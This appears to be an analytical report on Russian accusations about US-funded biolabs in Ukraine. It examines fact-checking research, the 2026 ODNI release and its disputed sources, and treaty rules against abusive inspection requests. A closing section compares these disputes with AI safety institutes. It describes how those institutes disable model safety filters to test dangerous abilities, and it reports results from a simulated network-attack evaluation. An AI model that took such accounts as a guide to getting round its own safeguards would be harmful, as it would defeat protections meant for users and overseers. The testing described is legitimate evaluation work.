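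Reciprocity kept Russia in the talks, because it could tell its own public and officials that the West was opening its sites too. It also allowed Russia to turn the discussion from its own weapons sites to American drug factories. A reciprocal offer would still be a useful way for a country such as Georgia to test an accuser. Lentzos suggested that Russia might be persuaded to host a visit as a way to begin talks on common standards. She noted that the World Health Organization already inspects Russia's smallpox store every two years.

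### Whether corrections change minds

Experiments give better evidence about the public than about diplomats. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, randomly assigned people in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom to see a false claim, the claim followed by a correction, or neither. Across 22 corrections, belief in the false claims fell by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while exposure to a false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still measurable more than two weeks later.

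Other corrections wore off sooner. *The Ephemeral Effects of Fact-Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions* (Carey, Guess, Loewen and colleagues, 2022) tested corrections of false claims about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada. The corrections reduced false beliefs at first, especially among the people most inclined to hold them, but the effect did not last, even when people saw corrections repeatedly. A ministry should therefore expect to repeat its answer each time the accusation returns.

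Bruns, Dessart, Krawczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Source and Source Trust in Prebunks and Debunks of Misinformation*, had 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland read false material on climate change or COVID-19. Some first read a warning about common misleading tactics, and others read a correction afterwards. Both helped, and the corrections worked slightly better. Naming the European Commission as the author made little difference overall, but among people who distrusted the EU, corrections attributed to the Commission did less to lower the credibility of the false material. By analogy, a denial from the American embassy would probably be least persuasive to the Georgians who most suspect the Americans, and a local doctor might persuade them better.

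Warnings can reach many more people than a detailed correction, but their effects are small. Roozenbeek, van der Linden, Goldberg and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media*, showed short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers then recognised the techniques about 5 per cent more often than people who had not seen the videos. This gain is worthwhile if the advertisements are cheap, but people who recognise a technique in a test may still believe a particular story about a laboratory.

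Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) found in *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation* that retractions worked better when they restated the false claim, although press officers often advise against repeating it. The mistake is to repeat the charge and say only that it is false. The EUfactcheck article comes close to this when it mentions stories of human experiments and says that fact-checkers have proved some of the claims wrong, without explaining how. A reader who has seen Giorgadze's list of deaths learns more if told that many of the patients were already close to death from liver disease.

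Officials should also be careful about telling people that they are surrounded by lies. *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips on spotting false news and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false statements, but also in true ones. A ministry that warns constantly about Russian disinformation could likewise make its public doubt the laboratory's own safety notices. Explaining one document at a time is less risky.

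## When officials and media in the funding country repeat the accusation

People correcting the weapons story also had to contend with Americans who repeated it, some of them in high office. According to Fortune (2022), a Twitter thread claimed on the day Russia invaded Ukraine that the invasion targeted American "biolabs", and the conspiracy website Infowars soon spread the claim. Many of the accounts that posted it cited Russian propaganda outlets, but two weeks later they could cite an American official instead.

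### Nuland's answer in the Senate

On 8 March 2022 Victoria Nuland, the US under secretary of state for political affairs, testified about the war to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Senator Marco Rubio asked her whether Ukraine had chemical or biological weapons. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-344*, she replied that "Ukraine has biological research facilities" and that Washington feared Russian troops might try to seize them. She added that American officials were working with the Ukrainians to keep research materials out of Russian hands.

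Rubio seems to have expected a plain no. He then mentioned Russian propaganda about a Ukrainian plot to release biological weapons, and asked whether Russia would be behind any such attack. Nuland said she had no doubt of it and called it a "classic Russian technique to blame on the other guy" what Russia was planning itself. The full exchange makes clear that she thought the weapons charge was false. But her first answer can be clipped and shown alone, and in it she responds to a question about weapons by talking about laboratories. She could have said just as briefly that Ukraine had no such weapons, that its health laboratories stored dangerous germs, and that nobody wanted soldiers breaking into them.

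Nuland's words changed as others passed them on. DeCamp (2022) quoted her correctly in *Nuland*, an article for Antiwar.com, but the headline called the sites "U.S. 'biological research facilities'", although she had said they were Ukraine's.

Greenwald (2022), in *Victoria Nuland*, used Nuland's testimony against the press. He wrote that fact-checkers had spent two weeks mocking, without evidence, the claim that Ukraine had biological weapons laboratories, and he asked how they could prove a negative. He was right that they could not prove it, since a journalist in Washington cannot know what happens in every laboratory in Ukraine, and "unsupported" would have been more careful than "false". But Nuland did not contradict the fact-checkers, because they had rejected a claim about weapons and she had confirmed that research facilities existed. Her worry about Russian troops and Ukraine's orders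 to destroy samples are both as consistent with lawful laboratories as with weapons laboratories.

### Broadcasters, politicians and a quarter of the public

The television host Tucker Carlson, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Donald Trump Jr. repeated the accusation, according to Byline Times (2026), and it spread from podcasts to Fox News. On 13 March Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman, posted a video calling it an "undeniable fact" that the United States funded 25 to 30 biolabs in Ukraine that were "conducting research on dangerous pathogens", as The Hill's *Kinzinger calls out Gabbard for Russian misinformation* reported. She also raised the possibility of gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists make a germ more infectious or more harmful to study it. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's Not-So-Shocking Revelation of U.S.-Funded Veterinary Biolabs in Ukraine*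 (2026) reports that Russian propagandists called her "our friend" and promoted the video widely.

Two Republicans in Congress responded to Tulsi Gabbard's video the same day. Senator Mitt Romney wrote of "treasonous lies", and Representative Adam Kinzinger called the video "actual Russian propaganda" and "traitorous". But the Pentagon had announced two days earlier that it had supported 46 sites in Ukraine, so her count was not inflated, and diagnostic laboratories do work on dangerous germs. Her remark about gain-of-function research was speculation. A reply that accepted her points about the laboratories and asked for evidence of gain-of-function research would have given her less to complain about. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026), she later said that she had accused neither the United States nor Ukraine of wrongdoing and was worried about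 the laboratories' security.

An online poll by The Economist and YouGov from 26 to 29 March 2022 asked 1,500 American adults about several stories the Russian government was promoting. YouGov (2022) summarises one as the theory that the United States "has been funding biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine". About a quarter thought it probably or definitely true, including 32 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of Democrats. The margin of error was about 3 points for the whole sample and must be larger for each party, but the 12-point gap is probably real. Only 17 per cent believed that Ukraine was staging attacks and blaming Russia, and the same share believed that many top Ukrainian officials were Nazis or Nazi sympathisers. People who liked QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, were more likely to believe such stories.

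The weapons theory may have done better than the others because it would be true without the word "weapons". Some respondents who had heard about Nuland's testimony may have answered "probably true" with ordinary laboratories in mind, so the poll is an unreliable measure of how many Americans thought their government was making germ weapons. A better survey would ask separately whether the United States had paid for laboratories, whether they were safe, and whether they made weapons. A single poll from the second month of the war also cannot show whether belief has grown since.

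### Gabbard's release of June 2026

Donald Trump later made Gabbard director of national intelligence, putting her in charge of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. In May 2026 her office told The Epoch Times that its searches had found American funding for over 120 biolabs in more than 30 countries, according to NTD's *US Funded More Than 40 Biolabs in Ukraine, Declassified Documents Show*. On 12 June, less than three weeks before she was due to leave the post to care for her sick husband, the office published a press release and four pages of documents.

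The release, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), repeats the figure of 120. In it the office asserts that:

- officials "knowingly withheld" evidence of the laboratories' existence and funding, and accused people who spoke about them of being foreign assets;
- many of the laboratories have studied highly contagious germs, in some cases including gain-of-function research, "with very little visibility or oversight";
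- new intelligence collection has turned up clinical trials at these sites that raise ethical, financial and security concerns.

The office's release does not allege that any laboratory made weapons. But NOTUS, an American news site, reported that Gabbard claimed the documents supported a theory of secret "bioweapons manufacturing" in Ukraine. The words it quotes from her video concern only the laboratories' existence and funding. Critics who attribute the weapons charge to her make the same mistake as Romney and Kinzinger, and allow her to answer truthfully that she never made it.

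The four pages in ODNI (2026) concern only Ukraine. They are numbered 10, 2, 3 and 5, so they probably come from longer sets. Page 10 is an intelligence assessment of a veterinary institute in Kharkiv that had received Pentagon money. Analysts, as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, judged that the institute "probably houses at least some dangerous pathogens" and almost certainly remained vulnerable to Russian information operations, seizure or damage. They also noted that in 2019 the institute had reported biosafety problems in rooms where staff handled Brucella, the bacterium that causes brucellosis. *Tulsi Gabbard Confirms What Had Been ‘Russian Disinformation’* (Zuesse, 2026) transcribes the page's heading, which describes the institute as an "Ongoing Target for Russian Disinformation". Zuesse nevertheless reads the release as a vindication of Moscow.

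Another page, headed "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported", lists germs from anthrax and plague to Ebola, Marburg and Lassa. The list does not distinguish live virus from test materials or from training in how to recognise a disease. The distinction matters because laboratories normally handle live Ebola virus only at biosafety level 4, and the highest level that the Daily Caller reports for the Ukrainian laboratories is 3. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine denies biolab claims as Gabbard map mislocates Kyiv* reports that the page's map wrongly puts Kyiv in the south of the country and includes a city called "Cherniv", apparently meaning Chernivtsi.

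A third page gives the cost, contractors and permits of four laboratories. Together they cost about $9.3 million, under 5 per cent of what the Pentagon says it spent in Ukraine. One is the anti-plague institute in Odesa, whose strain collection Russia had questioned in Geneva. For two laboratories, the page lists the permit to work with pathogens as "in progress" and cites the "Ukraine Embassy website". A government hiding these laboratories would be unlikely to have put their permits on an embassy's website.

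The last page is headed "Web of Connections to U.S. BW Defense Industry" (BW stands for biological warfare or weapons). According to Zuesse's transcription, the donors on it include the World Health Organization, the US Department of Agriculture and several American universities. The Belarusian Investigative Center's *Antifake / Factcheck 26 June* found project titles about a rapid test for bird flu and the spread of swine fever among wild boar, and found that the documents mention weapons work only as part of Soviet history.

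The four pages do not list the 120 laboratories or the 30 countries, identify a gain-of-function experiment or a clinical trial, or contain an order to conceal anything. The office may have better evidence in the pages it left out, but until it publishes them, nobody can check the count or learn what it counts as a laboratory.

### Was the public misled?

Gabbard's case has some merit. Prominent politicians called her a traitor for a video whose main factual claim was close to the Pentagon's own figures, and news reports often gave the impression that the laboratories themselves were a Russian invention. *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation* (Macias, 2026), a Fox News report, presents the release as an answer to that treatment. Washington's yearly BWC declarations also did not include a full list of the laboratories.

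But Gabbard is wrong that officials denied the laboratories' existence. The 2005 agreement with Ukraine was public, and the State Department described the programme openly in April 2020. Nuland confirmed the facilities in an open Senate hearing, under the administration that Gabbard accuses of the cover-up. The Kyiv Independent notes that the State Department's 2020 page is no longer available under the present administration. An accuser could later present its removal as concealment.

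The complaint about oversight is stronger. The Kharkiv institute reported its own biosafety problems, and the 2018 inspection in Odesa found real failings. But the published pages do not establish that there was "very little oversight." They show that Ukraine's health ministry issued permits for two of the four laboratories in 2010 and 2012, and a permit "in progress" may only mean that a building had not yet opened. To support its claim, the office would need inspection reports and a record of what American officials did about them. An audit of the programme could resolve much of this without mentioning weapons.

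The release does not support the weapons charge, and the page on Kharkiv counts against it. The analysts treated Russia's claim about a basement laboratory there as disinformation, and Gabbard's office chose to publish their assessment.

The laboratories existed, and at least two were badly kept for a time, but nobody has produced evidence that they made weapons. A speaker can use the word "biolab" to blur these claims, by proving that a laboratory exists, adding a true report of a poorly kept freezer, and leaving the audience to infer that it made weapons. Defenders also blur the claims when they call the whole story false, and anyone who then finds a contract for a real laboratory will think they lied. It is better to ask which claim a speaker means before answering.

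### Where the slides came from

Some of the harshest criticism came from Trump's own supporters. Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, said that Gabbard was "directly peddling Russian government propaganda" and that her office had put its logo on Russian graphics. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter associated with Gregory Koblentz, repeats Loomer's finding that the last two pages come "directly from a Russian disinformation briefing". It adds that none of the material is finished intelligence, meaning an assessment that analysts complete and review before it goes to policymakers, and that one document is a draft memo with unresolved margin comments. Koblentz has a stake in the dispute because he co-wrote the 2023 study that called the Russian accusations unfounded.

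The point about drafts looks sound for the map and the charts, which have none of the reasoning or confidence levels of an assessment. It is less damaging to the Kharkiv page, because an unfinished judgement can still be right. The judgement on that page weakens Gabbard's case more than it supports it.

The claim of Russian origin needs more care. Militarnyi's *U.S. Director of National Intelligence Caught Repeating Russian Propaganda* makes the most specific version of it. It says the page with the "web of connections" contains an internal working document of Black & Veatch, the American engineering company that managed the Pentagon's projects in Ukraine, and that a nearly identical graphic appears on page 83 of Russia's 2022 submission to the Security Council. DisinfoWatch, a Canadian monitoring project, is more cautious, writing that the page "may" reuse a Russian graphic and adding "if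 confirmed". A 2022 Russian briefing in the United Nations archive discusses Black & Veatch at some length, so the company was already part of Moscow's case, but this does not prove that anyone copied a page.

That evidence concerns only one of the two pages, so it supports a narrower claim than the one in the Pandora Report. The other page, on costs, cites an embassy website, and an American official could have compiled it without Russian help. Even if the first page matches the Russian version perfectly, Gabbard's staff and the Russian defence ministry could have had the same company document, since American agencies presumably had copies of their own contractor's papers. A mark that originated in the Russian version, such as an added label, a crop or a retyping error, would prove copying if it also appeared in the American one. Neither Militarnyi nor the Pandora Report identifies such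 a mark. ODNI could end the argument by saying which file the page came from.

The page's origin matters because Russia now cites the release as confirmation. If the page came from the Russian submission, Russia would be citing its own document to confirm its claim. If it came from American files, it would be a separate copy, but still only of a chart of laboratories, donors and research projects.

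### How Moscow and Kyiv used the release

Russian outlets and anonymous accounts took up the release within days. The monitoring group Antibot4Navalny told the Kyiv Independent that a Russian network known as Matryoshka had published at least six fake videos about it in a single day. Zakharova, still the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said the release was exactly what she and the defence ministry had been saying. In the United States, Senator Rand Paul and the former national security adviser Michael Flynn were among those who welcomed it, according to Conspiracy Watch, while the Democratic congressman Mike Levin called it recycled Kremlin propaganda. *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026), an Irish fact-check, compared it with the administration's other disappointing disclosures, on aliens, COVID-19 and Jeffrey Epstein.

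On 19 June Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who holds Kirillov's old post as head of Russia's biological defence troops, said that others had dismissed Russia's claims as disinformation but that the American documents had changed the situation. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that his ministry called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had broken the BWC. Rtishchev cited the map and its list of germs. Xinhua's report does not mention the Kharkiv assessment, which includes a warning about Russian disinformation.

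Ukraine's foreign ministry had replied on 13 June. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, quotes it as saying that Ukraine never developed, produced or stockpiled such weapons, and that the 2022 consultations confirmed none of the accusations and closed the matter. The ministry also described every laboratory in the programme as an ordinary health or veterinary one. The denial of weapons work fits the evidence, but the other claims are open to challenge. The consultations, held in Geneva, did not formally close the matter. Some of the American equipment went to Ukraine's defence ministry, a link that Washington had published but Kyiv was still leaving out four years after the first round of accusations.

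In September Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the United States and Ukraine had not answered Russia's questions and that this proved they could not dispute its facts. Kommersant (2026), in *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, reported his remark alongside Gabbard's release. Both governments had responded with technical presentations in Geneva, though Russia may call these inadequate. On 20 October the Russian foreign ministry went further, saying that an analysis of projects at laboratories in Ukraine had led it to conclude that they had developed components of biological weapons, according to Moskva 24 (2026), in *МИД РФ заявил о разработке компонентов биооружия в лабораториях Украины*. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, also holds its yearly debate in October, and American diplomats who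 reject the charge in such meetings now have to explain a release from their own intelligence chief.

If Moscow believes the American pages are new evidence, it can file another complaint under Article VI and attach them. The other Security Council members would then receive both the map and an American assessment that Russia was running a disinformation campaign against the Kharkiv institute.

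## How treaty rules can limit abusive complaints

A second Russian complaint would face the same Security Council voting rule as the first. An investigation needs nine of the 15 votes, and any permanent member can veto it. This protects a falsely accused state that has a veto or the backing of a state that does, but it also protects a real violator. Two later treaties, on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, give the decision to larger elected councils and allow penalties against accusers who abuse the procedure.

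### Other ways to start an inspection

Under Article IX of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on another member's territory or under that member's control. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, find the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision. If both have seats, nine abstentions among the other 39 members are enough to let the inspection proceed.

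The accuser must explain the basis of its concern and refrain from unfounded requests. After the inspection the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs.

Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection happens only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council vote for it, and they have 96 hours to decide. The accuser must rely on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical information that a state has lawfully gathered itself. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. These rules have never been used because the treaty is not in force. Several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

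The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons needs no vote. Any UN member can report an attack, and the Secretary-General decides whether to send experts from lists that governments supply. The experts still need permission from whoever controls the site. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked for an inquiry into an attack it blamed on rebels. The team was in Damascus that August when rockets hit opposition-held suburbs, and within weeks it confirmed that the rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin. It had no mandate to name the attacker, but the case shows that an accuser cannot control what neutral experts will find.

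According to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a Russian state media report, Russia, China and 16 other states asked the Secretary-General in October 2026 to review the mechanism's 1989 rules. Biology has changed a great deal since then, so a review is reasonable in principle. But the passage Sputnik quotes proposes no specific change. If a review gave Security Council members a say over each mission, the mechanism would lose its main advantage.

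### The 2022 complaint under each rule

| Procedure | Effect of abstentions | Likely result in 2022 | Error it risks more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article VI | Help the accused | Rejected, as happened | Blocking a true charge |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | Help the accuser | Inspection | Indulging a false charge |
| Test-ban treaty | Help the accused | Rejected | Blocking a true charge |
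| Secretary-General's mechanism | No vote | Outside its scope | Missing weapons that nobody has used |

If the BWC had included Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2022, Russia could first have asked for an explanation, and the accused state would have had to provide one within 10 days. Russia gave Washington the same deadline that June, although the documents it sent were mostly unreadable.

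Russia would then have had to name a site instead of submitting a 309-page dossier about a national network and asking for a general inquiry. The best candidate would have been the anti-plague institute in Odesa. Russia already controlled the laboratories its army had captured, but its troops never reached the institute, and its most detailed claim was about the institute's strain collection.

The chemical treaty's Executive Council would have had 12 hours to stop the challenge inspection, and it probably would not have had enough votes. In April 2018 the Council voted on a Russian proposal for a joint inquiry with Britain into the Skripal poisoning. Fifteen members voted against, six voted in favour, and 17 abstained. The 15 votes were enough to defeat the proposal, but stopping a challenge inspection takes 31.

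The Security Council's vote on the biological complaint supports the same conclusion. Britain and France voted no, and five of the members that abstained called the evidence insufficient. Those seven made up 54 per cent of the 13 members other than Russia and the United States, well short of three-quarters. Calling evidence insufficient is also a milder judgement than calling a request abusive.

Inspectors would therefore probably have gone to Odesa. The chemical treaty gives the host up to 108 hours after the team enters the country to let it into the site. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The host may cover sensitive papers and limit access to some rooms, but must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a breach. Russia could have proposed an observer. Ukraine could have refused, but the inspectors would have recorded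 the refusal in their report.

The team would probably have found what Ukraine's own inspectors found in 2018, a small collection with poor records. Russia would have quoted the findings on the records, but the cautious governments in Geneva would have had a neutral account of whether the institute had large fermenters or machines for milling spores. This would probably have served Ukraine better than the vote of 2 November, which left the facts unexamined and let Moscow keep saying that nobody had answered its questions.

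The war makes this judgement less certain. Russia was firing missiles at Ukrainian cities that October, so Ukraine might have had to choose between endangering the inspectors and seeming to hide something. The benefit to the United States is also less clear, because a visit to Odesa would not have shown what American recipients did with Ukrainian samples, and Russia would have needed a separate request to inspect a site in the United States.

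Under the test-ban rule, Russia would have needed 30 votes, and only eight states, including Russia, had signed the joint statement in Geneva. The papers it captured would not have counted as technical information, and biology has no equivalent of the seismic stations that can supply such information. Moscow could not have blamed the defeat on Western vetoes, and the Council could have suspended its right to ask again. The accused would have been better off than they were after the Security Council vote, but nobody would have inspected the laboratories.

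The Secretary-General's mechanism covers only the alleged use of weapons. Kirillov's 2018 claims about swine fever and infected ticks would have fitted it better because they implied that someone had released the diseases. Experts could have compared the strains on both sides of the border.

### Blocking true charges and indulging false ones

The American charge over the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk is a good test of these rules, because it was true but looked doubtful. A Soviet veto would have stopped any complaint to the Security Council. Under the chemical treaty's rule, Moscow would have had to admit inspectors to the military compound or openly refuse. The compound's staff would have had several days to clean up, so the inspectors might have found nothing, and the Soviet Union could have claimed that the inspectors had cleared it.

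The test-ban rule, which requires 30 votes out of 51, or 59 per cent, might have blocked that charge too. The nearest comparison is the General Assembly's vote of December 1980 on an inquiry into yellow rain, which passed by 78 to 17. Only about 51 per cent of the UN's 154 members voted in favour. An accuser can therefore win by more than four to one among governments that take a position and still fall short, because many others prefer not to offend either side.

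Changing the number of votes so that inspections are easier to start means that more true accusations are investigated, but so are more false ones. A false accusation disrupts an innocent laboratory for several days and causes it some embarrassment, while blocking a true one may leave a weapons programme running. This is a reason to make a single inspection easy to obtain, but a much weaker reason to allow a tenth on the same accuser's word.

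Requirements for the request itself can do more to separate honest accusers from dishonest ones. An honest accuser can easily name a site, send legible documents and wait for a reply. An accuser who mainly wants publicity takes a risk by naming one site, because inspectors can then go there and report that the claim is wrong.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Requesting one is risky for a government that suspects a violation, because it has to reveal some of what its intelligence services know, including the location of the suspected site. The accused then has days to move or destroy evidence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser has in effect helped to clear it. The accused can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own sites.

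Governments also have less confrontational options. After the Skripal poisoning in 2018, Britain asked the chemical inspectorate to test samples on British soil, a request that did not need Russian consent. In October 2021, 45 members used the clarification step of Article IX to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

The United States also weakened the procedure with its 1998 law implementing the treaty, which lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception, and other governments could cite the American law to justify their own refusals. Long disuse probably makes the problem worse, because the first request would now look like a grave escalation.

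Nobody can measure whether Article IX deters violations without being used. There is more evidence about abuse. Because the procedure is so hard to stop, it might have attracted frivolous requests, but no state has made one in almost three decades. Since 2022 Russia has repeatedly accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals but has not asked for a challenge inspection. This may mean that bad-faith accusers avoid a procedure whose findings they cannot control. This is not strong evidence, since honest accusers have avoided the procedure too.

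### The BWC working group

BWC members are discussing whether to create checks of their own. The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. The group decides by consensus, so both the accuser and the accused in the 2022 dispute must accept anything it recommends.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chairman circulated that October, contains no rule in its verification passages for stopping or penalising abusive complaints. On verification, it mainly proposes another working group to study on-site checks, compulsory declarations, a possible permanent organisation and ways to look "rapidly and credibly" into alleged breaches. The new group would work by consensus and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special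 conference sooner. According to UNODA, Canada and an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction held a briefing on disinformation during the August 2026 session, but it was a side event outside the negotiations.

Two smaller proposals in the draft would have helped in the Ukrainian case. The first would have members list their foreign assistance projects in their yearly declarations, which would fill the gap Russia complained about in the American ones. The second would set up a shared collection of lessons from voluntary transparency visits.

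The working group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. Its December session ended with about half of the draft agreed, according to CBW Events, which publishes Richard Guthrie's daily reports on BWC meetings. In February 2026 delegates agreed that there should be a new verification group but disagreed about its task. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), also from CBW Events, reports that the United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy them. Other delegations wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include the promise of scientific cooperation in Article X. A state denied an export licence could then raise the denial as a compliance problem, which seems a poor use of inspectors.

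Members also disagreed over whether every verification measure must be legally binding. Some argued that only binding measures can work, and others wanted a mix of binding and voluntary ones. In August the American delegation questioned the reference to legally binding measures, and India asked for verification to apply equally to all members, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia pressed the group to consider earlier proposals for new declarations, including its own proposed form for declaring military laboratories abroad. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions, although the United States also held up several paragraphs.

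Consensus is itself in dispute. On the last afternoon in August, Russia asked to mark a whole paragraph on the proposed science advisory body as not agreed because it was linked to the principle of consensus, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. The same disagreement would arise over any inspection rule. If starting an inspection required consensus, every member, including the accused, would have the kind of veto that only the five permanent members of the Security Council have now.

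At the August session, a Dutch diplomat used language from Article I to find compromise wording for most of the remaining points on what the verification group would discuss. By the end of the session, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These agreements are provisional, and no state has to keep to them if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

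The tenth and last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, so there is no result yet. Guthrie reports that some individual delegates already wonder whether a different forum might work better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but it bans only the use of weapons, so inspections under it would not cover an accusation like Russia's about Ukrainian laboratories. Even if the session succeeds, members will have agreed only to discuss inspections.

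### Would a standing inspectorate have disarmed the charge?

The best evidence that inspectors might have answered Russia's biological complaint is their response to another accusation it made against Ukraine. In late October 2022, the same week it lodged the complaint, Russia said Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Kirillov gave the briefings on both accusations. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to check. The agency said it had inspected one of the sites a month earlier and found nothing undeclared. Its inspectors then visited three locations, and on 3 November it reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. Other governments thus had a neutral answer in less than two weeks, but they still have none on the biological charge, which the Security Council rejected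 on 2 November.

The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits because germs are harder to account for. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count declared material, and radioactive traces are hard to remove, but a few cells can grow into a new stock after the inspector has gone. Even so, the charge against the Ukrainian laboratories was partly about quantity and equipment, which inspectors could have checked.

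Critics answer that an inspectorate would also help a dishonest accuser. Russia could have requested inspections of one Ukrainian site after another, each time tying up staff who were trying to run a health service during a war. Inspectors' reports would list small faults that Russia could quote. A hostile state might also use a visit to learn where dangerous strains are kept and how well they are guarded. The worry is not only about Russia, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq for its own eavesdropping.

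These objections apply mostly to inspections that begin with an accusation. If the inspectorate chose routine visits across many countries, an accuser would have no control over the timing. The visits would also produce records before any accusation was made, as the earlier nuclear inspection did in the October 2022 case. Under the protocol abandoned in 2001, visiting inspectors might have pointed out the Odesa institute's poor records, and the institute might have corrected them, long before anyone could use them against Ukraine. A routine system could still miss a hidden site, as the United States said in 2001, but Russia's accusation concerned laboratories whose locations were public.

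For investigations on request, the chemical treaty's rule is the better model because it excludes the accuser and the accused from the vote and does not let abstentions block an inspection. But its penalty for abuse is too weak, since paying a share of the costs would hardly trouble a large state. The test-ban treaty's power to suspend an accuser's right to make further requests would matter more to a state that planned a series of requests.

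A penalty for abusive complaints should depend on the accuser's conduct, not on whether the charge proves wrong. Cuba's charge in 1997 was probably mistaken, but it concerned one flight and one insect, and Cuba asked Washington for an explanation first. A council that punished Cuba for it would discourage other small countries from reporting real outbreaks. In 2022, Russia withheld readable copies of its evidence and kept adding claims during the meeting. A council could have suspended Russia's right to request inspections on those grounds without ruling on what Russian officials believed.

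## Why AI safety institutes are open to the same kind of accusation

A council can penalise an abusive accuser only where a treaty gives it that power, and no treaty yet covers the defensive work that several governments do on artificial intelligence. Their AI safety institutes, which go by various names, test AI models for dangerous abilities and study safeguards. Some of this work looks as alarming to outsiders as a defensive laboratory's stock of anthrax. If states ever agree to limit AI development, they will probably exempt safety research, and sooner or later one state will accuse another of hiding development behind the exemption.

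### What the institutes do

Britain set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It belongs to the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test the most advanced models, often before release and with the developers' cooperation. AISI's first trends report drew on two years of tests in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

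The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. The centre also has to assess "adversary AI systems" and any malign foreign influence that comes with using them.

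China divides the work differently. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its nominal counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, represented the country abroad but had not been set up to test models as of June 2025. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, does test models. In July 2025 it published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that it anonymises most of its results.

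Japan has had an AI safety institute since 2024, and Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others have similar bodies. Many belong to an international network that met in Seoul in July 2026. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents, models that act by themselves over many steps, leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led the cyber tests. The members were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how each model scored.

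### Work that resembles the danger

Companies build filters into their models to block dangerous requests. Some let the institutes switch these filters off, so that testers can learn what a model could do if a thief or a clever user got round them. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with American models whose filters they had disabled, although the public versions keep them. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. An accuser could truthfully write that two governments removed the safety locks from American AI and measured how far it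 could break into a business.

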